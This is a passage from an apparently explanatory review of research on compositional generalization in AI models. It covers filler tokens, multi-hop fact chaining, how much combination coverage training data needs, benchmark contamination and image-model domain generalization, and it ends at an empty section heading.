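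Filler tokens did not help older models, but they helped some later ones. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler, but warns that larger models might differ. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics, and that repeating the problem worked about as well. The earliest model to benefit was Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no gain on arithmetic. By 2026, some models hardly needed filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, without writing out any steps, got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without filler and 100% with it.

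To see what filler can and can't add, write *h* with a subscript *t* and superscript *ℓ* for the vector at position *t* after layer *ℓ*. In a standard transformer, that vector depends only on vectors from the layer below, at the same or earlier positions:

$$h_t^{\ell} = f_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, h_2^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_t^{\ell-1}\right).$$

Information can move from one filler dot to a later one only by going up a layer. In a model with 60 layers, a hundred dots add 6,000 layer computations, but no chain of dependent steps from the question to the answer can be longer than 60. Filler therefore adds only parallel computation, while a chain of thought also adds sequential computation, because each written word carries earlier results back through all 60 layers.

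Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied how the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 use the extra positions that filler adds. On short systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, since no position can use later text. In DeepSeek V3, intermediate values appeared at the filler positions in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, as they did at the answer position without filler. The computation looked like an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions.

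The filler positions hold information that the model uses, so the dots do more than put the model into a better format for answering. Brauer and colleagues showed this by copying the activations at these positions from one question into the model's processing of another. On questions that add a recalled fact to a given number, the first question's answer typically moved from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidate outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two recalled facts, both numbers were usually still readable at the filler positions, but their sum was missing.

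Gemini 3 Pro's number of layers can't have been an absolute barrier on the questions it gets right only with filler, since filler adds no layers. But limited depth may still have made those questions harder. With more positions searching in parallel, a model might find the bridge entity a few layers earlier and have enough layers left for the second lookup. Extra width would then make up for limited depth up to a point, which would fit the failure on four hops, where models failed even with filler. The gains are also hard to reconcile with a strict version of layer-local storage, because a fact stored only in the lower layers would be unavailable to the upper layers at every position.

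### The state of each gap

The table gives dates because the evidence is more recent for some gaps than for others. A gap counts as closed when large models are close to perfect on the harder cases.

| Gap | Latest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three chained facts, all in the prompt | At least 94% for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models (October 2026) | Closed for large models |
| Chained facts from memory, with a chain of thought | 96.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 (January 2026) | Closed |
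| New sentence structures in COGS | Gap of 6–11 points after fine-tuning (2022), from over 60 points in small networks (2020) | Narrowing, mostly for reasons other than size |
| New combinations in CFQ | Gap of 66 points for fine-tuned PaLM at 8 billion parameters and 46 at 62 billion (2022) | Narrowing with fine-tuning, widening with in-context learning |
| Two chained facts from memory, answered at once | 9.7% for GPT-4 and 60% for Gemini 3 Pro (January 2026) | Narrowing |
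| Four or more chained facts from memory, answered at once | At most 12% for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models (October 2026) | Open |
| Nodes two steps apart in a random network, answered at once | 9–40% for the same three families (October 2026) | Open |
| Longer examples in GeoQuery | Gap of 29 points for PaLM with 540 billion parameters (2022) | Open when last measured |
| Reversed facts from memory | 33% for GPT-4 on parents it had just named correctly (2023) | Open when last measured |

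## How much of the space of combinations must training data cover?

According to the coverage account, more data closes a gap by bringing test cases within reach of cases the model has already seen. Chang and colleagues defined "within reach" precisely enough that a program can list the covered inputs before anyone trains a model. A person can also apply their definition by hand if the dataset is small enough.

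### Coverage in a dataset of nine questions

Each row of this table is for one person, and each column is a question about that person. The nine filled cells are the training data, and the dashes mark questions missing from it.

| | Birthplace | Birth year | Spouse | Place of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performer of "Imagine" | Liverpool | 1940 | Yoko Ono | – |
| Author of *In His Own Write* | Liverpool | 1940 | – | – |
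| Performer of "Instant Karma!" | – | 1940 | – | New York |
| Performer of "My Sweet Lord" | Liverpool | 1943 | – | – |

The first three rows describe John Lennon and the last describes George Harrison, but neither name appears in the training data. Every question has the two-hop form

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_2\big(f_1(x_1, x_2),\, x_3\big).$$

For example, *x₁* could be "performer", *x₂* "Imagine" and *x₃* "spouse". The function *f₁* maps *x₁* and *x₂* to Lennon, the bridge entity, and *f₂* maps Lennon and *x₃* to his spouse.

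Two descriptions are functionally *k*-equivalent if the training data contain at least *k* of the same questions about both, and the answers to all the shared questions match. The performer of "Imagine" and the author of *In His Own Write* have two shared questions with matching answers, so they are 2-equivalent. The performer of "Instant Karma!" shares only the birth-year question with each of them, and the answers match, so it is 1-equivalent to both but not 2-equivalent. The performer of "My Sweet Lord" has the same birthplace as the performer of "Imagine" but a different birth year, so those two aren't equivalent for any *k*.

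The substitution graph has a node for each of the 16 possible questions. An edge joins two questions if swapping equivalent parts turns one into the other. The *k*-coverage of the training data is the training questions plus every question connected to one of them by a path. With *k* = 1, the coverage includes five of the seven missing questions, all but the two about "My Sweet Lord". With *k* = 2, it includes only one, the spouse of the author of *In His Own Write*.

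A higher *k* requires more evidence before a swap, but the swap can still be wrong. Ringo Starr, who performed "Photograph", was born in Liverpool in 1940, as was John Lennon. If the training data gave only the birthplace and birth year of the performer of "Photograph", 2-coverage would include the question about his spouse, and the swap would give Yoko Ono as the answer. Coverage therefore identifies the questions that a learner relying on swaps would answer confidently, though not always correctly.

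### One shared context is not enough in practice

Chang and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on two-hop questions about 50 arbitrary tokens. They used random lookup tables instead of facts, so the networks had no other regularity to exploit. They built training examples from only 70% of the entries in each table, which left about 61,000 possible training inputs.

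With 5,000 training examples, every held-out combination of familiar entries was within 1-coverage. A learner that needed only one shared context would have got them all right, but the networks needed more. With 10,000 examples, they quickly learned combinations with many shared contexts, while those with few lagged behind even after extensive training. Accuracy became nearly perfect only at about 20,000 examples, a third of the possible inputs.

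Accuracy on inputs outside coverage stayed at the chance level of about 2%, however long training lasted. Those inputs needed a table entry that never appeared in training, and because the table was random, no learner could have inferred it. These failures are therefore weak evidence about the networks, and failures inside coverage are more informative.

The networks' activations were consistent with the idea of swapping. Pairs of tokens with the same intermediate answer produced similar activations, and the similarity was stronger when the pair shared more contexts in the training data. Changing these activations also changed the answer. But they didn't generally resemble the network's vector for the intermediate token, so a researcher trying to find that token in the network could miss them.

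### How the data requirement grows

Chang and colleagues prove that a learner limited to *k*-coverage can handle every in-distribution combination of *n* tokens if the number of training examples *N* is at least on the order of

$$n^{c}, \qquad c = 2.5 - \frac{0.5}{k},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. For *k* of 2 or more, they also prove that some two-hop tasks need this much data.

A rough count shows where the exponent comes from. There are *n*³ possible inputs, so a random training set contains any particular one with probability *p* = *N*/*n*³. It contains the same question about two given descriptions with probability *p*². With *n* possible questions, the two descriptions share about *np*² on average, and the chance that they share at least *k* is roughly (*np*²)*ᵏ* when that average is small. About *n* descriptions lead to each intermediate answer, and each of them needs at least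 one equivalent partner, so

$$n\,(np^2)^k \gtrsim 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \gtrsim n^{-\frac12-\frac{1}{2k}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = n^3p \gtrsim n^{2.5-\frac{0.5}{k}}.$$

Even if every description has a partner, the descriptions could form separate clusters. The full proof uses results on random graphs to show that they all link up at about the point where each has a partner.

The predicted exponent is 2 for *k* = 1 and 2.25 for *k* = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as *k* grows. The researchers measured it by finding the smallest dataset on which a network reached 99% accuracy within 100 passes after fitting its training data. The measured exponent was 2.26 for two hops, close to the prediction for *k* = 2. It was 2.43 for a task that works out two intermediate answers separately and then combines them, and 2.58 for three hops. A network that groks might need less data if it trained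 beyond the 100-pass limit.

At an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by 2^2.26, or about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. If 50 tokens need 20,000 examples, 100 tokens need about 96,000 and 200 tokens about 460,000. The required share of the possible inputs falls from 33% to 20% and then 12%. Larger versions of the task can therefore be covered with a smaller share of their possible inputs, but the number of examples needed still rises steeply.

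Adding parameters barely changed these growth rates. With 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the two-hop exponents were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28, and the three-hop exponents were 2.61, 2.50 and 2.60. For the task with two separate intermediate answers, the exponent fell from 2.47 to 2.35 and then 2.17, which could be a real benefit of size or measurement error. The researchers checked that three-quarters of each reported dataset size was too little, so a reported size could be up to a third too high, enough to shift an exponent by about 0.2 over the range they tested. Larger networks might still need less data by a constant factor, which would not change the exponent.

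The two-hop exponent for Mamba, a network that doesn't use attention, also fell within the predicted range. This suggests that the growth rate isn't specific to transformers.

Training with a chain of thought lowered the three-hop exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data needed by 3.4 instead of 6. The exponents for two, three and five hops also became nearly identical, which is expected if writing each step turns a chain into a series of single lookups. An exponent below 2 can't hold for the whole task as the number of tokens keeps growing, because each of the *n*² possible first-hop pairs has to appear at least once.

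### When one variable acts along two paths

Suppose a question asks how old the performer of "Imagine" was when the song came out. The title determines both the performer, John Lennon, and the year. The same question about "Instant Karma!" has a different answer, even though Lennon performed that song too. So "the performer of 'Imagine'" and "the performer of 'Instant Karma!'" are no longer interchangeable, a problem Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity.

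In their version, *x₂* feeds into both *f₁* and *f₂*, so two pairs with the same intermediate answer can replace each other only if they also share *x₂*. With 50 tokens and random tables, a pair has about 50 possible partners in the ordinary two-hop task, but only about one that also has the same *x₂*. The same amount of training data therefore allows far fewer swaps.

The networks failed to generalize fully even with 50,000 training examples, which covered most of the possible inputs. A network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than one with 96 million, and Mamba failed in a similar way. A GPT-2 network reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, so the design could represent a good solution. But its activations grouped pairs by the combination of intermediate answer and *x₂*, which means it had learned a separate version of each intermediate answer for each value of *x₂*.

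Chain of thought helped, but the trained networks still fell short of perfect accuracy. Once a network has written the intermediate answer, the last step no longer depends on *x₁*, so the network could ignore that token and still be right. The remaining errors therefore look like a failure of learnability. Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may explain some of the trouble language models have with planning, where an early choice often affects the outcome in several ways. They haven't tested this on real planning problems.

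### Tasks where larger networks did generalize

Redhardt and colleagues found that both more data and larger networks helped on a different kind of task. Their modules are random matrices, and each task asks a network to compute

$$y = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{m} z_m \Theta_m\, x\Big).$$

Here *x* is a list of 16 numbers, the *Θ* matrices are the modules, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A module's weight *z* is between 0.5 and 1 if the task uses that module and zero otherwise. The output matrix *Ω* is the same for every task. The network receives *x* and a description of the task. Fresh values of *x* were available throughout training, so the researchers could vary the number of tasks without running short of examples of any task.

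The researchers held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks and used R² to score the networks on them, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Scores rose with the number of training tasks, and the number needed to score 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough training tasks, adding neurons or layers improved the scores of plain feed-forward networks. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than those networks.

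The way a task was described had little effect on scores. With 16 modules and up to three per task, scores were between 0.95 and 1.00 whether the description was a list of weights, a sentence, a scrambled code or a few worked examples, though the less direct descriptions sometimes required larger networks. The same overall pattern appeared in a grid world where each task combined several preferences, but accuracy was lower, at 82–92%.

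Redhardt and colleagues' proof that the neurons need grow only linearly with the number of modules works by building a suitable network. Its first layer adds the weighted modules together, which takes a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules. The next layers multiply the result by *x*. A ReLU network can't multiply directly, but it can approximate squares with short straight lines, and squares are enough because

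$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}.$$

The number of combinations never enters the count, since the network builds each task from its modules when it needs it.

On held-out tasks, a linear decoder could recover the module weights from trained networks' hidden activations with an R² of 0.90–0.99. When the task was described by worked examples, a linear decoder had an R² of −0.23 on the description itself and 0.90 on the activations, so the network had computed which modules the task used. The module weights were also easier to decode from networks that generalized better. Even when the description simply listed the module weights, networks that failed to generalize lost this information in their deeper layers.

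The researchers saw a similar but weaker pattern in four image generators, which they tested with prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. The generators did better on the types of prompt whose parts were easier to decode from the generators' activations, and decodability accounted for 49–76% of the variation in success. Decodability and success could both depend on how common the parts are in training images, so this doesn't show that better representations caused the successes.

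Adding more tasks didn't help when one module never appeared in training, or when training never combined one group of modules with another. Performance suffered in both cases. Rare modules also lowered the score, but a few unusually common ones did not. A network can memorize the handful of tasks that contain a rare module without learning what that module does in general.

### More examples or more combinations

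Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues at Google (2020) had already tested how much adding training data alone could help. In *-CFQ*, they built versions of the CFQ benchmark with up to 41 times as many questions and a wider range of grammar, while keeping the transformer's size and the number of training steps fixed. When the training and test questions came from the same source, errors stopped falling at around 100,000 to 300,000 examples. With the widest grammar, which had 799 rules, the error levelled off at about three times that of the base grammar, which had 412.

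New sentence structures raised errors more than new vocabulary did. Adding 43 rules, mostly for new sentence structures, raised errors almost as much as the full expansion. Adding 326 rules, mostly for new vocabulary, raised them much less, even though it allowed far more possible questions. The size of the space is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to cover.

Tsarkov and colleagues also varied compound divergence, which measures how differently the training and test sets combine the same rules. Even with the largest training sets, of nearly 900,000 examples, errors were about ten times higher at a moderate divergence of 0.2 than at zero. Errors at 0.2 were still falling as the training set grew, so more data might have helped. The researchers suspect that results on ordinary test questions levelled off mainly because the model size and number of steps were fixed, so the levelling-off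 doesn't show what would happen if the model grew along with the data.

Adding questions from a related domain helped when the model had only 10,000 examples from the test domain. When it had 100,000, adding a much larger set of related questions raised the error rate, apparently because they diluted the test-domain examples. Giving the test-domain examples at least half the weight mostly prevented this harm, but the related questions still had limited benefit.

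In the later paper *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the number of examples and the number of combinations separately. They trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, using some pairings for training and testing the networks on the rest. When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one training pairing, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on unseen pairings than on seen ones after they quadrupled the number of images.

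That failure was almost inevitable, because if every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of such images can show whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape. The experiments that added variety provide stronger evidence. With the total number of images held constant, networks generalized better when each property had more possible values and training included nearly all the pairings. Adding pairings without adding values also helped.

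Accuracy on unseen pairings was close to chance when training included fewer than 10% of all pairings, 60–80% when it included 25–75%, and above 90% on most datasets when it included more than 75%. The test conditions favoured high accuracy, because the networks chose among labels they had been trained on and the researchers used the test set to pick each network's best checkpoint.

At the highest levels of variety, the networks' representations became close to additive, with the vector for a red square roughly equal to a vector for red plus a vector for square. In an exactly additive representation, three pairings determine a fourth:

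$$u_{\text{blue square}} = u_{\text{blue circle}} - u_{\text{red circle}} + u_{\text{red square}}.$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network has an additive representation, seeing each value in two pairings is enough for it to classify all the other pairings. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 pairings. But the proof assumes the network already has this representation, and their own networks developed a strongly additive one only after seeing most of the pairings.

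Pretraining on large image collections partly solves the problem. The researchers used two pairings per value to extract additive vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image models. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property, but no model did well on everything. One reason may be that LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, lacks examples of most adjective-noun pairings, and even common words rarely appear together in it.

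### Covering every pair in robot tasks

Training data can include every pair of choices without including every full combination. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one of four objects, put it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons. That makes 64 tasks, but 16 are enough to include every object-container, object-button and container-button pair. If the objects, containers and buttons are each numbered from 0 to 3, one such set consists of the tasks where the button's number is the remainder after dividing the sum of the object's and container's numbers by 4.

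A robot trained on 16 such tasks succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. With the same total number of demonstrations spread over all 64 tasks, it succeeded on 78.6% of attempts overall. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, because the robot saw each training task more often. With other training sets of a given size, the robot succeeded more often on an unseen task when more of that task's three pairs had appeared in training.

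Four tasks are enough to show every object, container and button once, but a robot trained on only four had a 0.4% success rate on the rest. Further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised success to 54.7%, while training from scratch on the same number of demonstrations gave much worse results. So the robot had mostly learned the movements before the further training, which suggests that it originally failed at linking instructions to them. The 54.7% doesn't measure generalization, because the robot had by then seen a demonstration of every task.

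Which pairs matter depends on the task. In another experiment, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but its instructions named a container only for the second object. It had to use that instruction to choose a different container for the first. Wang and colleagues kept 12 training tasks but reduced the number of different pairings of first object and second container from 12 to four. Success on unseen tasks fell, and the robot more often put the first object in the container reserved for the second.

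A robot that received only the instruction for its current step generalized well on the task with buttons, where the steps are independent. It did worse at keeping the two objects apart, because the instruction it needed was missing from its input. Removing irrelevant instructions from the input can therefore reduce how many combinations the training data must cover, but only if the designer knows which instructions are irrelevant.

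These tasks are small, and longer ones may require training data that covers triples or larger groups. In a test with human demonstrations in a different simulator, success rates were similar on seen and unseen tasks, but both were only about 12–13%, so the test is weak evidence that the method also works there.

### Why the results are compatible

Chang and colleagues found that extra parameters helped little, while Redhardt and colleagues found that they clearly helped. Their tasks differ in how many separate things a model must learn to handle every combination.

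| Task | Possible combinations | Separate parts to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop lookups with 50 tokens (Chang and colleagues) | 125,000 | 5,000 table entries |
| Six modules chosen from 32 (Redhardt and colleagues) | 906,192 | 32 matrices |
| Ten colours and ten shapes (Uselis and colleagues) | 100 | 20 values |
| Pick, place and press (Wang and colleagues) | 64 | 12 choices |

Doubling the number of tokens, *n*, in the lookup task quadruples the number of table entries, and each entry is arbitrary. Even a perfect learner would need data that grow at least as fast as *n*², so the measured exponent of 2.26 is close to the minimum. The finding that model size has little effect is therefore good evidence about how much data arbitrary lookups require, but much weaker evidence that larger models never find general procedures, since these tables contain few regularities for such procedures to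 use.

Doubling the number of modules, by contrast, only doubles the number of matrices. Each module also makes the same contribution regardless of which others it is combined with. A network that learns to add modules together can reuse each one across a vast number of tasks.

Counting parts gives only the minimum number of combinations needed, because the training data must also show what each part does. Four robot tasks include all 12 choices, but each object always appears with the same container and button. A robot could learn one fixed routine for each object and fit the training data perfectly. The images in which colour always matched shape and the module groups that never mixed had the same flaw. In each case, only new combinations can reveal which part is responsible, however many examples of the old ones are added.

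The form of the input may explain why the robot needed a quarter of the combinations and the image networks needed about three-quarters. The robot received a separate token for each choice and used a pretrained vision system, whereas the image networks had to learn from pixels that colour and shape are separate properties.

Chained facts are arbitrary, like entries in a random table, and also reusable, like the modules. A model must have seen the name of Lennon's spouse somewhere, but the same fact can answer a question by itself or serve as either hop of a chain. Chang and colleagues' main two-hop task prevented this reuse by giving each hop its own table, so it may overstate how many chained examples a network that can reuse facts would need.

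## What do studies that vary training data and model size separately show?

In the coverage experiments, researchers chose every training example, so they could work out in advance which test cases the training data covered. A realistic pretraining corpus is far too large for researchers to choose every example. They can still hold a model's design and size fixed while adding or removing one kind of data, or hold the data fixed while training models of several sizes.

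### Adding near-copies of test questions

Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They searched 1% of its pretraining data and all its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each passage and each test question into a vector, so that texts with similar content had similar vectors. For two programming benchmarks, a language model then checked 100 of the closest passages to each question in each of five datasets for semantic duplicates. A stronger model reviewed the reported matches.

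Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data for copies of test questions, but none of the several published filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The true number of duplicates is probably higher, because the search covered little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates that people had identified.

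To test whether duplicates raise scores, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on the originals of both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy on the half without duplicates rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and accuracy on the other half rose by about as much. Training on exact copies raised accuracy no more than training on rewritten questions, and training on passages that only resembled MuSR questions changed it by less than three points.

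The model's size stayed fixed, so a benchmark score can rise sharply without a larger model. The score also rose on questions with no duplicate in the fine-tuning data, so the model wasn't simply recalling answers. It must have learned something about MuSR puzzles in general, possibly a procedure for solving them. Its training examples included step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and solutions from a better teacher model produced larger gains, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating good reasoning.

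TrueDetective, a control benchmark of detective puzzles, was meant to test whether the improvement extended beyond MuSR. Accuracy on it stayed between 28% and 30%, close to the roughly 24% expected from random guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show a moderate improvement.

For programming, by contrast, training on rewritten MBPP questions raised accuracy from 46% to 54% on the half of MBPP without duplicates, and from 55% to 67% on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Because the gain carried over to HumanEval, the generalization was not shallow. Training on exact copies of MBPP questions added 17 points on the copied half, but only about two on the other half and none on HumanEval. Varied wording may therefore have helped the model learn a more general skill, while repetition encouraged memorization.

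On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewritten questions did not help. This was a poor test, because Olmo's training data already included exact copies of about half the benchmark. The developers have since fixed this error.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question, and they mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate for each question. In three models of 7–9 billion parameters, accuracy on the half of MuSR without duplicates ended 10–11 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data. For Olmo, more than half of this difference arose because the model fine-tuned on clean data got worse late in training. The total share of duplicates may also be unrealistically high for a single benchmark, since duplicating 125 questions at once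 made them 5% of all the fine-tuning examples.

These experiments support the coverage account's claim that larger datasets can raise benchmark scores without a larger model. They don't show how much of the past improvement came from dataset growth. Larger models might have improved even without the duplicates, and none of these experiments compared models of different sizes on the same clean data.

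### Removing near-copies, then a whole style of image

The opposite experiment is to remove training data that resembles the test data and retrain the model from scratch. This takes a great deal of compute for a large language model but is feasible for CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. CLIP recognizes objects in sketches and paintings much better than earlier models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs. This may be because CLIP's web data already contained many similar sketches and paintings.

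In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested a narrow version of this idea. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet, then removed every image from CLIP's training data that was even more similar to the test image. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining data, which contained no closer matches to the test images than ImageNet does.

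Removing 8.3 million near-copies of test images from a training set of about 201 million images lowered accuracy on a test of sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet that did equally well on ordinary photographs would score only about 14% on the sketches, so the near-copies accounted for about 5 points of a 36-point advantage. On ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other renditions, removing 5.7 million near-copies lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

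This is weaker evidence against the coverage account than it seemed at the time, because the procedure removed a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembled a test image, and left most other sketches in place. When many of the same researchers later examined the reduced dataset, they found that it still contained about 11 million renditions.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, which gave them a collection of 57 million images, almost all of them photographs. They then trained CLIP on this collection and on others of the same size.

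| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing renditions from CLIP's training data cut its accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce its accuracy on photographs. Training on more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. On most of the rendition tests, the model trained on photographs had about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on a random web sample, whether both were trained on 4 million images or 57 million.

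The two studies agree if "similar data" means renditions in general rather than near-copies. CLIP doesn't need a near-copy of a particular sketch, but much of its ability to recognize sketches depends on having seen many renditions of one subject or another. The second study shows that neither CLIP's training method nor a large number of photographs is enough by itself. It doesn't show whether a larger network would do better with photographs alone, because every CLIP model in the comparison was the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for other sizes, but they base that on earlier work by others.

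Photographs still helped models recognize renditions, since models that started with more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy. A strict version of the coverage account, in which only training images in the tested style help, can't easily explain this.

Training on other styles can help too. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP on photographs combined with different selections of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches, while keeping the datasets about the same size. Accuracy on sketches of the tested objects was 19.5% when the training images were almost all photographs, 30.1% when they included every style except sketches, and 44.3% when they also included sketches of those objects. Adding the other styles therefore closed a little over 40% of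 the gap between 19.5% and 44.3% without changing the model's number of parameters.

Adding sketches of other objects did not reliably help. Accuracy fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%, when these objects were also among the possible answers on the test, and rose to 36.9% when they were not. A likely explanation is that a model whose only training sketches show cats and cars can learn the shortcut that any sketch must show a cat or a car, and so gives one of those answers for a sketched dog.

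Variety also had limited benefit for quick drawings, on which accuracy stayed poor even when training included all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the model's internal features for these drawings overlapped little with its features for other styles, so what it learned from those styles helped little.

### Language models without modern text

Researchers can withhold an entire subject from a language model by training it only on text published before that subject existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models on English text from before 1931, which predates digital computers and Python. The largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and legal cases. They also trained a model with the same architecture on modern web text, using the same amount of computation.

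They gave HumanEval, the programming test from the Olmo experiments, to a series of such pairs. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The web-trained models solved far more problems, but the older-text models improved slowly and steadily with scale. Scale here means training computation, so the trend doesn't show whether extra parameters or extra text was responsible.

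The older-text models had to get nearly all their information about Python from the examples in the prompt. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the required decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

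Levine and colleagues suggest that this success reflects some understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model with 100 attempts could also succeed by copying a function from the prompt and happening to make the right small change. A stricter test would count only first attempts or use problems whose solutions differ more from anything in the prompt.

The older-text models were trained on text that predates Python, so near-copies of the test can hardly explain their successes. Their improvement with scale is modest evidence that a model can get better at using unfamiliar examples without having seen the subject before. The coverage account can still explain why the web-trained models did so much better, since their training data included code.

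The twins' training texts also differed in quality, because the old text came from scans and ordinary scanning software makes many errors. In a separate experiment, models trained on such software's output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Poor text quality is still unlikely to explain most of the programming gap, because talkie performed similarly to its twin on basic language and arithmetic tests.

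The separation by date was also imperfect. The 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, so the filter must have missed some modern documents. Some of them could have contained code, although the simplicity of the models' programs suggests that they were trained on little of it.

Larger models would show whether the improvement continues. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a model at roughly the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text.

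### Growing a model on a fixed set of facts

All of these experiments changed the data. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead trained models of many sizes on the same facts. One of their datasets was a real knowledge graph, with 310,116 facts that link 14,505 entities through 237 kinds of relation. They held out facts that a model could work out from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The model had to pick the right entity from ten options without writing out any reasoning steps.

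Larger models fitted the training facts better, but with long enough training, test loss on the held-out facts fell as models grew and then rose again. The larger models had begun to overfit, learning the particular training facts at the expense of the patterns behind them.

The rise appeared only when training went on too long. When the researchers compared each model at its best point in training, the larger models matched the best result but didn't beat it, so extra parameters beyond a certain size brought no benefit. Long training on a dataset this small means many passes over the same facts, so the rise is a poor guide to ordinary pretraining, which repeats much less of its text.

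Wang and colleagues call the smallest model that comes within a small margin of the best result the optimal size. They found that it grows roughly in proportion to a measure of the graph's complexity, which they call graph search entropy:

$$H(G) = N_e\left(\log_2 \lambda + H^r\right).$$

*N*ₑ is the number of entities, and *λ* measures how many links are available to a random walk through the graph at each step. If every entity has eight outgoing links, *λ* is 8 and its logarithm is 3 bits. The last term, *H*ʳ, measures the remaining uncertainty about which kind of relation the walk follows.

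Each extra bit of graph search entropy raised the optimal model size by about 124 parameters. Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities with eight links each. If the links contribute 3 bits per entity and uncertainty about relations adds 2, the graph search entropy is 50,000 bits. A graph of the same kind with 20,000 entities would have 50,000 more bits, so its optimal model size would be about 6.2 million parameters larger.

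That works out to about 0.008 bits per parameter, compared with the 2 bits per parameter that earlier research found for storing facts. The earlier figure measures information in the process that generated the facts, while graph search entropy measures the uncertainty of moving around a finished graph, so the 250-fold difference doesn't show how much harder reasoning is than memory. The linear fit is imperfect, with an R² of 0.85, although it predicted the optimal model size for the real knowledge graph well.

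Changing the data had effects that adding parameters did not. Adding facts improved the best achievable result. Increasing the share of training facts that followed from others also helped, until the models had seen enough examples of each pattern. These results support the coverage account, at least for this task. They are consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that the data requirement grew at about the same rate for all their model sizes, but not with Redhardt and colleagues' results on modular tasks, where larger networks clearly did better.

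The finding rules out only the simplest version of the algorithm account, in which a larger model always learns a more general procedure from the same data. Many of the experiments replaced names with random numbers, so models couldn't use word meanings as clues, but ordinary sentences contain far more regularities that a large model can use. When Wang and colleagues wrote the facts as sentences, the results were noisier, although the largest model still wasn't always the best.

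*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that small GPT-2-style models can learn to chain facts without writing intermediate steps, but that the training data they need grows exponentially with task difficulty. Even a large increase in data could therefore be too small for a model to learn a harder task.

### Growing a model on fixed web text

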